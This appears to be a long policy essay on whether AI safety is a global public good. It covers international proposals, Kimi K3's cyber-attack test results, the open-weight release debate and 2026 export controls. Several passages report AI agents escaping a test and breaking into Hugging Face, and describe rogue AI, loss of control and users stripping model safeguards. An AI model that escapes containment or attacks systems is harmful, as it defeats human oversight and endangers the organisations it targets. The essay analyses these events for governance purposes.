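They find a possible path in the history of nuclear, aviation and food safety, where rules began locally or nationally and then spread. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station led to reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards. AI rules might develop this way, but only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from. They also write that some AI risks may be rapid and borderless, and that adding safeguards after deployment would be far harder, so the historical path suits a faulty hospital triage program better than a system that copies itself across the internet.

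On equity, they expect some developing countries to view safety requirements the way many viewed limits on carbon emissions, as a brake on growth. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country takes part but richer countries, which emitted more, carry more of the burden. Blomquist and colleagues want any global framework for AI to include training and transfers of knowledge. They think developing countries shouldn't wait for the abundance that safe AI might bring, because a government with no part in writing the rules could lose both the early benefits and its say in later decisions.

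They also report criticisms of the concept of a global public good. Postcolonial critics of climate policy argue that neutral-sounding agreements have given powerful states a means of economic control. Others object that a theory about correcting market failures does little to address unequal access, a point critics made about Covid-19 vaccines. A person who can't afford a vaccine may have a right to it even if the market is working normally. This objection is close to the merit-good case for access to AI, and the economic theory behind the safety framing can't answer it.

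### The Venice statement

Scientists had used the phrase six months before the paper, in September 2024, when researchers from China and the West met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Gardels reprints their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The participants included Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. They wrote that the global nature of AI's risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". They called for global governance of those risks in the same sentence, but none of their recommendations was to share AI itself.

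They wanted states to create an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. It would ensure that each country adopted minimum precautions, including model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires" (signs of danger that trigger a response). Later it could verify compliance, and countries could make compliance a condition of access to their markets.

Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross certain red lines. The group had drawn these lines in Beijing earlier that year to rule out AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. A model well below these lines would need only limited testing. For a more capable one, the developer would write a safety case, which is an argument that the design is unlikely to cause harm, as engineers do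 in other dangerous industries. States could require independent experts to approve the case before training continued or the model went on sale. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut a model down if someone ran it in a setting it wasn't designed for.

They also proposed independent global funds for research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. Part of the money would pay for developing methods such as audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips, which would let states check each other's claims without exposing secrets.

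The funds are the usual remedy for free riding. The threat to market access also addresses it, because countries can exclude a free rider from their markets but not from the benefits of safety. The plans for monitoring and shutdown assume that the developer still controls the model, so these rules would make it very hard to publish the weights of a highly capable model.

Money on the scale of the proposed funds has not appeared. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that Canada is investing $150 million in Bengio's efforts to build a safer AI. Under the Venice ratio, that would be enough safety funding for $450 million of AI research worldwide, or about six training runs like the one the UN advisory body priced at $70 million.

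The Chinese participants could sign without giving up the access framing. In July 2024, Chinese academic and government institutions had released a report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Blomquist and colleagues, it treats shared knowledge and the ability to govern AI as the public goods, puts safety alongside reliability and fairness, and stresses balanced development. K. Jia and J. Zhao, evidently the Kai Jia and Jing Zhao of the 2025 paper, helped write the report. A year later, at the same conference, the Chinese government said that AI itself could become an international public good.

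### Bengio's case for managing AI itself

Bengio has also applied the phrase to AI itself. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, an essay published in December 2025, he argues that transformative AI creates three catastrophic risks: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI systems (Bengio, 2025). He concludes that societies will flourish alongside AI only if they recognise these risks as global and manage AI as a global public good.

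Bengio uses the phrase because of AI's dangers, so "manage" is the important word in that title. A Chinese official could use the other half in a speech on open models. In a talk that ITU summarises, Bengio said that advanced AI must not be left solely to market forces or geopolitical rivalry. In his slides for a European financial-stability body, he makes the same point about human-level AI and calls for treaties and for technology to verify compliance, on the model of past efforts to avert nuclear catastrophe. Globethics' *Safety vs Innovation?* lists the open-sourcing of powerful models among the things he warns against.

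The ITU page that reports Bengio's talk also covers a discussion of whether open-source AI could make the technology more inclusive. Shan Zhongde, a Chinese vice minister of industry and information technology, said there that open source belongs to the global community. He and Bengio could both call AI a global public good and still disagree about whether a company should publish its most powerful model.

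| Text | The global public good | What its supporters ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's action plan, July 2025 | AI, as something it could become | International cooperation and wider access |
| Venice statement, September 2024 | AI safety | Registration, safety cases and research funds |
| Bengio's essay, December 2025 | Transformative AI | Joint management of global risks |

In Kaul and colleagues' terms, an open-weight release makes a model public in consumption, while Bengio seems to want advanced AI to be public in decision-making. Under his approach, many countries would share decisions about models that fewer people could obtain. Similarly, governments protect the eradication of smallpox partly by keeping the known stocks of the virus in two laboratories, which the World Health Organization inspects.

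Bengio's three risks make joint decisions necessary because reducing one can increase another. Keeping powerful models from terrorists leaves them with a few companies and governments, which could abuse them. Publishing the models would reduce that advantage but also give terrorists access. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) had already asked who would control such power, to what ends, and whether it could threaten democracy. Shared control would address both dangers if great powers accepted an institution above them, but his slides on incentives suggest that they won't do so willingly.

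### Governments and laboratories in 2026

By September 2026 many governments were reasoning as Blomquist and colleagues had. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a test and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports 22 endorsements. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

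These requests resemble the Venice proposals, but the passages quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) don't include the phrase "public good". Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also made the argument without using the phrase, saying in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation".

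Two days after the launch, the Security Council heard from Bengio and the heads of two leading laboratories. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification. Both asked governments for measures that a single company has little reason to provide, though Xinhua doesn't report either calling safety a public good.

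Singaporean officials have come closest to the phrase. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes work with partners so that AI will "serve the global public good", and Teo closed her speech with the hope that AI "serves the public good". Both use "public good" to mean the general welfare. More governments and laboratories use the public-good reasoning than explicitly claim that safety is a global public good.

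### Safety for members only

Governments already share some safety information selectively. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. Their joint text, printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), provides for passing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes an agreement that lets the two countries' institutes exchange information on what frontier models can do. Safety testing can also be sold. Singapore is setting up a scheme to accredit outside testers of AI systems, whose customers will presumably pay them.

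Suppose the British institute finds that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software. If Canadian hospitals receive a warning and take precautions, but hospitals in Ghana learn of the flaw only when attackers use it, then Canada's protection is a club good.

A defender of the framing can reply that secrecy is sometimes necessary, since publishing the flaw before anyone has repaired it would help attackers everywhere. Once a free repair exists, Ghana can install it too. Governments also publish some of what they learn. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports a British plan to release best practices for evaluating models in July 2026. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* (2026) describes the 2026 Singapore Consensus, in which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out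 priorities for safety research.

This reply is convincing when harm is prevented at the source. If testers persuade a developer to repair a dangerous model before release, Ghana benefits as much as Canada does. The reply is weak for defence against models already in circulation, because countries without early warnings and skilled staff are then more likely to be harmed. A government that justifies its spending on cyber defence as a contribution to a global public good ought to say when other countries will get the warnings.

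### Whose definition of safety

A country that leads in AI could call its competitors' models unsafe and keep them out of its market. Safety cases and audits would also cost a large company a small part of its budget but might put a start-up out of business. The Venice proposal on market access would give whoever writes the standards considerable power over trade. Xi expressed the same suspicion when he complained about "overstretching" national security.

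Canada's plans show how this could happen. In September 2026, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with his G7 counterparts a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). If only G7 ministers chose the tests, seven rich countries would be judging the Chinese models that many poorer countries use for free. The board may never be created, since in December Solomon called the need urgent but didn't say whether governments had agreed to it (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*).

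Officials from developing countries have raised the problem themselves. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026) describes a session at India's AI summit on how developing economies could help set safety standards and avoid being "rule-takers". But distrust of the leading companies doesn't always mean opposing safety rules. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in September that a few technology companies were promoting a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN, and he wanted more regulation.

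The Venice scientists' thresholds would partly address this objection. A Kenyan company with a small crop-disease model would face only limited testing, while the heaviest duties would fall on the developers of the most capable systems, most of whom are in rich countries or China. Differentiated responsibilities would also lighten the burden on poorer countries. Chinese scientists helped write the proposals, so the definition of safety in them is not purely Western.

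The list of governments that endorsed the Call for Control is better evidence. It includes the leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, but Hindustan Times reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on it. If international safety rules mainly protected the countries leading in AI, we would expect those countries to be keener on them. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump as rejecting any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI.

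The companies may see it differently from their governments. Common standards can suit laboratories that already employ people to meet them, including the two run by Altman and Amodei. A government can also reject a global institution and still cite safety when it restricts exports on its own. The suspicion is therefore most convincing where one state or a small group writes the rules, and less so where countries without a frontier laboratory also vote on the thresholds.

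### What a country without AI gains

Preventing a catastrophe would benefit people in Malawi as much as people in the United States. But Malawi's government can't point voters to a prevented disaster the way it can point them to a clinic with a working diagnostic tool. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the General Assembly that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models and be able to audit the systems it uses.

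Macron's combination includes one reply, that safety policy can also give poorer countries practical help. Countries that import AI rely on systems they didn't build and often can't inspect, which Teo lists among Singapore's main concerns. A health ministry that can test a foreign diagnostic tool on its own patients gains some safety and learns whether the tool is worth buying. The Call for Control asks for countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. If rich countries paid for that access, poorer ones could use it straight away, though it wouldn't provide chips or electricity.

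In earlier comments to an American advisory committee, Bengio argued that countries without AI capabilities also need to pass safety laws and accept international monitoring, because computer and biological viruses can easily cross borders. In return, he said, these countries should receive some of AI's benefits.

He had to offer them something besides safety because safety is a public good. If other countries prevent a catastrophe, Malawi is safe whether or not it signs the treaty, so the promise of safety gives it little reason to sign. Governments that want its signature need to offer something they can withhold, such as access to models or computing power.

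## The release of Kimi K3 and the dispute over open frontier models

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on many tests. DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated. People could use K3 only through services that Moonshot controlled until 27 July, when the company published the weights. By then, American officials were discussing how to discourage companies from using the model.

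### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as the model in the earlier cost example, and uses 104 billion of them at a time. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the weights, the model accepts text, images and video and can take in about a million tokens at once. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) lists the download at 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot's own service at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price is $6 per million tokens, five times that of Kimi K2.5 in January. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) still describes K3's price as dramatically lower than that of comparable American models.

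Moonshot's own licence for K3 requires any business that sells access to models, and whose group has taken in more than $20 million over 12 months, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Graham and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold, while a company that runs K3 only for its own staff should owe nothing. The licence therefore weakens one benefit of open weights, the freedom to move between competing hosts. Willison counted seven providers offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, and most charged the same as Moonshot.

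Moonshot compares K3 with other models on 45 benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, K3 scored 93.5, between two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 (92.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (94.1). K3 beat both on a test of long programming jobs but trailed both on research-level physics. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself and acknowledges that Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35 per cent of the programming jobs, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

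The description doesn't report how often K3 refuses dangerous requests. On one in-house benchmark that includes cybersecurity tasks, Moonshot counted how often rival models refused or fell back, and Fable 5 did so on 14 of 80 tasks. Those refusals may annoy programmers, but a regulator would also want the figure for K3.

### What outside testers found

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and must turn it into a working attack. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in an average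 of 20.

The second test is a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model, had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

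K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions of those models keep them on. For an ordinary criminal, K3 is therefore less far behind the American models than the scores suggest.

The testing company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a task in a suite of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, but it completed nothing in a harder suite that uses real targets. K3's rank also varies outside cybersecurity. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested models on finding errors in mathematics papers. K3 found 48.8 per cent of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found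 77.4 per cent.

### Why publication is final

Between 16 and 27 July, Moonshot could have closed a hacker's account, added a filter or withdrawn K3. Once people had downloaded the weights, it could not control their copies in any of these ways. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training. CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2, finding that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

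Diffusion and restraint therefore conflict most directly when a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private can spread the model while restraining its use, for example by selling access to a hospital and refusing a fraudster. Once the weights are published, both can use the model. A developer also cannot undo publishing too early, whereas one that waits too long can still publish later, although a clinic will have gone without the model in the meantime.

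*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of release options, with releases to approved users falling between closed services and unrestricted downloads. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, used this intermediate option in August for that model's successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company admitted that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released.

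Better safeguards might one day keep working after a model's weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveys possible methods but finds that private companies currently have little incentive to develop them. As with other safety work, most of the benefit would go to people who aren't the companies' customers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

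If open models gain each new skill some months after closed ones, defenders have those months to prepare. AISI estimates the gap by finding the closed model whose scores are closest to an open model's and counting the months between their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks, including the 32-step one. The short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a cybersecurity expert.

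On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a model less than seven months older. From these results, AISI put the overall lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The upper limit understates V4-Pro's lag, since V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step network than a closed model seven months older that wasn't among the leaders even when it came out.

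In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, measured on an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks. Its October figure, in *Open-weight models*, is larger but covers only cybersecurity. CAISI has also measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

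| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |

These figures don't show that the gap is closing steadily. AISI's estimate of the gap has narrowed, but Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag in general ability at three months. None of the figures covers biology separately, where a gap might matter most. AISI also warns that it can't tell whether open models stall on long attacks because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models sometimes generalise less well than their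 scores imply.

The choice of test matters. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that an American developer, which they didn't name, had tested the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and found that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Zhipu model was probably GLM-5.3, and Epoch's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with models older than Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right, because Epoch averages over many tests, but the developer, unlike Epoch, competes with Zhipu.

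### What one developer's delay buys

Suppose a closed model gains a hazardous skill in January. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, an open model will have the same skill between May and August. Banks and hospitals have until then to fix any weaknesses the skill would let an attacker exploit.

Suppose three developers of open models reach that level in May, June and August. The first waits three months and publishes in August. The second doesn't wait, so anyone can download the skill in June. The first developer has given up three months of users and publicity, and the world has gained one month. If all three wait three months, the skill first becomes public in August and the world gains the full three months.

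If developer *i* is ready on date *rᵢ* and waits *dᵢ* before publishing, the skill becomes public on the earliest of the dates *rᵢ + dᵢ*. If another developer would publish first, waiting longer has no further effect. Delay is therefore close to a weakest-link good, like Hirshleifer's sea wall, except that a developer far behind the others does no harm by publishing immediately.

Developers near the frontier in 2026 were close behind one another. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to publish its weights too. Moonshot could reasonably have thought that waiting would mostly benefit Alibaba. Z.ai's two-week delay was still useful because it let its partners look for flaws before attackers had the same tool, but it couldn't postpone the spread of capabilities that another open model already had.

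The January date is also less certain than the example suggests. Researchers measure the gap from the day a closed model comes out, but its developer may have had the capability months earlier. Defenders get more time than the measured gap if the developer warns software makers at once, but if it says nothing, they may not know that their time to prepare has begun.

### The case for publishing anyway

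Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues for releasing model weights. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed it. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. They say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine.

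The best evidence for the first point came from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, the company asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no outside company could refuse or read the request. This shows that defenders need a capable model they control. It's weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and was still good enough. An American company could also give known defenders a less restricted version of its model, although a hospital in Accra might wait a long time for approval.

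Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Somebody still has to patch each one and persuade users to install the patch, whereas an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July that broad access might well help attackers more than defenders. His example was biology, which the letter doesn't discuss. An attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. His objection is strongest there and weaker for software, which companies can sometimes patch within days.

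Outside scrutiny depends partly on access to weights. AISI's researchers need them for some of their safety work, and the joint test of K3 covered only selected tasks because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. But the letter's comparison with open-source software holds only in part. Maintainers can repair a flaw in a program, and honest users will install the update. If a published model turns out to help with attacks, the developer can fix the next version, but people who want that help will keep the old one. Giving weights to independent testers before the public would provide much of the scrutiny without that risk, though it would do less for university researchers who aren't approved testers.

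The signatories also worry about a few companies controlling advanced AI, and closed models have had failures too, as when agents running on OpenAI's closed models attacked Hugging Face. Open weights give customers an alternative. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. But Moonshot alone decided when to publish K3 and on what terms. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes a much harsher view from Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which later signed the letter. Ball warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

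Another argument is that K3 adds little danger because criminals already have other tools. The right comparison is with GLM-5.2, which they could use freely the day before K3's release. K3 scored 32 per cent against GLM-5.2's 24 on the browser test and got six steps further into the simulated network, which is a noticeable increase but not a new kind of threat. However, if each developer compares its model only with the last one published, every release may look like a small step, even when a year of releases has taken open models from no successful multi-stage attacks to several. Attackers can also afford many more attempts with open models. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

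There is little evidence from real attacks. The House committees cite public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models for serious attacks, but not that the attacks would have failed without them, since the same attacker might have managed with older software and more time.

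### Ban, disclose or test

American officials also accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, a technique called distillation. Moonshot denied it. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the dates made it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect on K3. The House committees, however, cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale.

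*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with the companies on it. Officials also discussed security warnings, limits on government purchases, and emergency powers over commercial transactions. Just Security calls the use of export controls "puzzling" here, since the aim would be to restrict what Americans obtain from abroad.

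A ban would do little about hacking. Amodei pointed out that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models, and everyone outside the United States could still download the weights. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". This adds a safety condition to the access framing, so which models qualify depends on which capabilities are judged dangerous. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that judgment because K3 competes with its products. Many of the letter's signatories do too, since they sell chips, rent out computers or build on free models.

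A ban makes more sense as a response to the House committees' other worries. The committees fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models and that a model may behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect. They compare the models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. A third worry, that data will flow to China, applies mainly to Chinese-run services. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) recommends treating those services separately from weights that a company runs on trusted domestic machines, which need not send anything back to the developer.

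K3's licence may give the US government a way to restrict the model. An American cloud company that wants to sell K3 needs a contract with Moonshot, and the government can forbid a contract far more easily than a download. Graham and Xu think Moonshot accepted this risk in exchange for revenue.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation, though Zhipu was already on it. In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, state publicly that they use Chinese models. Disclosure would tell customers what they were using, but it wouldn't make any model safer. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

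Just Security instead proposes testing every highly capable model, American or Chinese, open or closed, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Models that passed could enter the American market, and regulators could remove them later if new tests found a fault. China could hardly object in principle, because it already requires foreign and domestic models to pass a content review before they are offered to its public. Amodei also wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, with exemptions for weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

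A common test would be fairer than a ban on one country's models and would reveal more about the danger. But barring a model that fails from the American market would affect only its sales. If Moonshot published such a model, American banks would stop using it, but hackers everywhere would keep their copies. To protect people from misuse, the test has to come before publication, and a government with authority over the developer, which for K3 is China's, has to enforce the result. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks Beijing might agree to it, at least for biological weapons. Just Security would prefer a neutral international agency whose findings every government accepted.

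No such rule existed in July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, including the finding that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights four days later, as planned.

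## Washington and Beijing restrict foreign access to frontier models in 2026

Five weeks before Moonshot launched K3, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use its newest models without a licence. China had no export rule written for model weights when Moonshot published K3. In October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed requiring licences to send the weights of the largest Chinese models abroad.

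Both governments turned to export controls, the restraint a state can impose most quickly, because the licensing offices and penalties already exist and no other country has to agree. But these controls restrict access by location and nationality, so they keep a technology from foreigners and leave it available to users at home, regardless of what either group intends to do with it.

### The June letter to Anthropic

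On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter signed by the secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence for something the general rules would allow without one. It typically sends one when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a weapons programme or a foreign military. It doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first. Nvidia received one in August 2022 that stopped sales of its best AI chips to China.

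Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when it happens inside the United States. Anthropic could therefore need a licence before a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could work on the models.

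The law firm calls the step unprecedented because the controls covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. Export law developed to control transfers of things such as machines, software and blueprints. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights. Under the letter, answering her required a licence. Cloud companies that resell access also had reason to worry, since they don't always know their users' nationalities.

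Anthropic already declined to serve customers in China, so most of the people who lost the right to use the models were in countries on good terms with the United States. Canadians and Germans, for example, needed permission to use Fable. American pressure on Chinese companies eased slightly in the same month. A Shenzhen trade bulletin of 22 June listed both the order, which it described as a ban on "foreign parties" using two AI models, and a decision by the Commerce Department to hold off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to its Entity List.

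By 30 June, when Mayer Brown wrote about the order, the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. The Shenzhen bulletin of 6 July reported that the department had revoked the order, so it lasted at most 24 days.

Fear of misuse could partly explain the order, since Anthropic itself had judged an earlier model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. But it doesn't explain why the order depended on nationality, requiring a licence for a hospital in Oslo but not for an American fraudster. Fear of hostile governments doesn't explain it either, because the order also covered allies. The order may have been a stopgap, with the department closing access to everyone abroad and then readmitting those it trusted. If so, the quick reversal counts in the department's favour, though it gave foreign users no assurance of access to the next model.

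Foreign governments had few remedies, and most could not count on being among the "trusted partners" that the G7 was discussing. When Chinese officials argued for open models in Geneva on 7 July, they could cite a recent case in which a paid subscription to an American model had depended on one official's signature. The case was unusually strong evidence for the access framing, though critics could answer that China might restrict foreign access too.

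### From talks with companies to Announcement No. 48

Chinese regulators were already discussing tiered export controls on frontier models with the main Chinese AI companies, according to July reports cited in *AI出海与出口管制*, an article on the legal site Mondaq. The talks reportedly covered the export of model weights and cross-border transfers of core training data. Also in July, Xi encouraged open source in Shanghai.

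The government had used this kind of list for AI in August 2020, when it restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations and AI interfaces. This gave it a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. In the view of ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, a similar sale would need an export licence under the new rules, even if the company had moved its registration abroad.

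On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. Its two parts have different legal force, but news reports often treated them as one.

One part is a draft in which the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Of the AI technologies, six would be banned and 17 would need a licence, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

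The other part took effect the same day and requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register with the Commerce Ministry first. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreigner take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. Exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October must also be registered. Registration informs the ministry but is not a licence, and exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions and suspects that officials want better data before deciding what to license.

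The ministries made no quick decision after the comment period ended. On 1 December, the Korean law firm Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) said the ministries had yet to determine the final scope. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also treated the list as a proposal. So in early December companies had a duty to register technologies that the ministries might still drop from the list.

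### Three tests for model weights

The draft would restrict the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of computing to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities when the company exports it.

Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training a model or making it run faster.

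The three tests also apply to models that were not trained on "important data", a category in Chinese law for data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health, although some reports gave the opposite impression. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as a separate ground for restriction, and so does Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A model trained entirely on public web pages would need a licence if it were large enough. A small hospital model could also need one because of the records its developer used, even if the records never left China. If a company trains a model on "core data", a more sensitive category, and provides it as a service, the draft would prohibit the export altogether.

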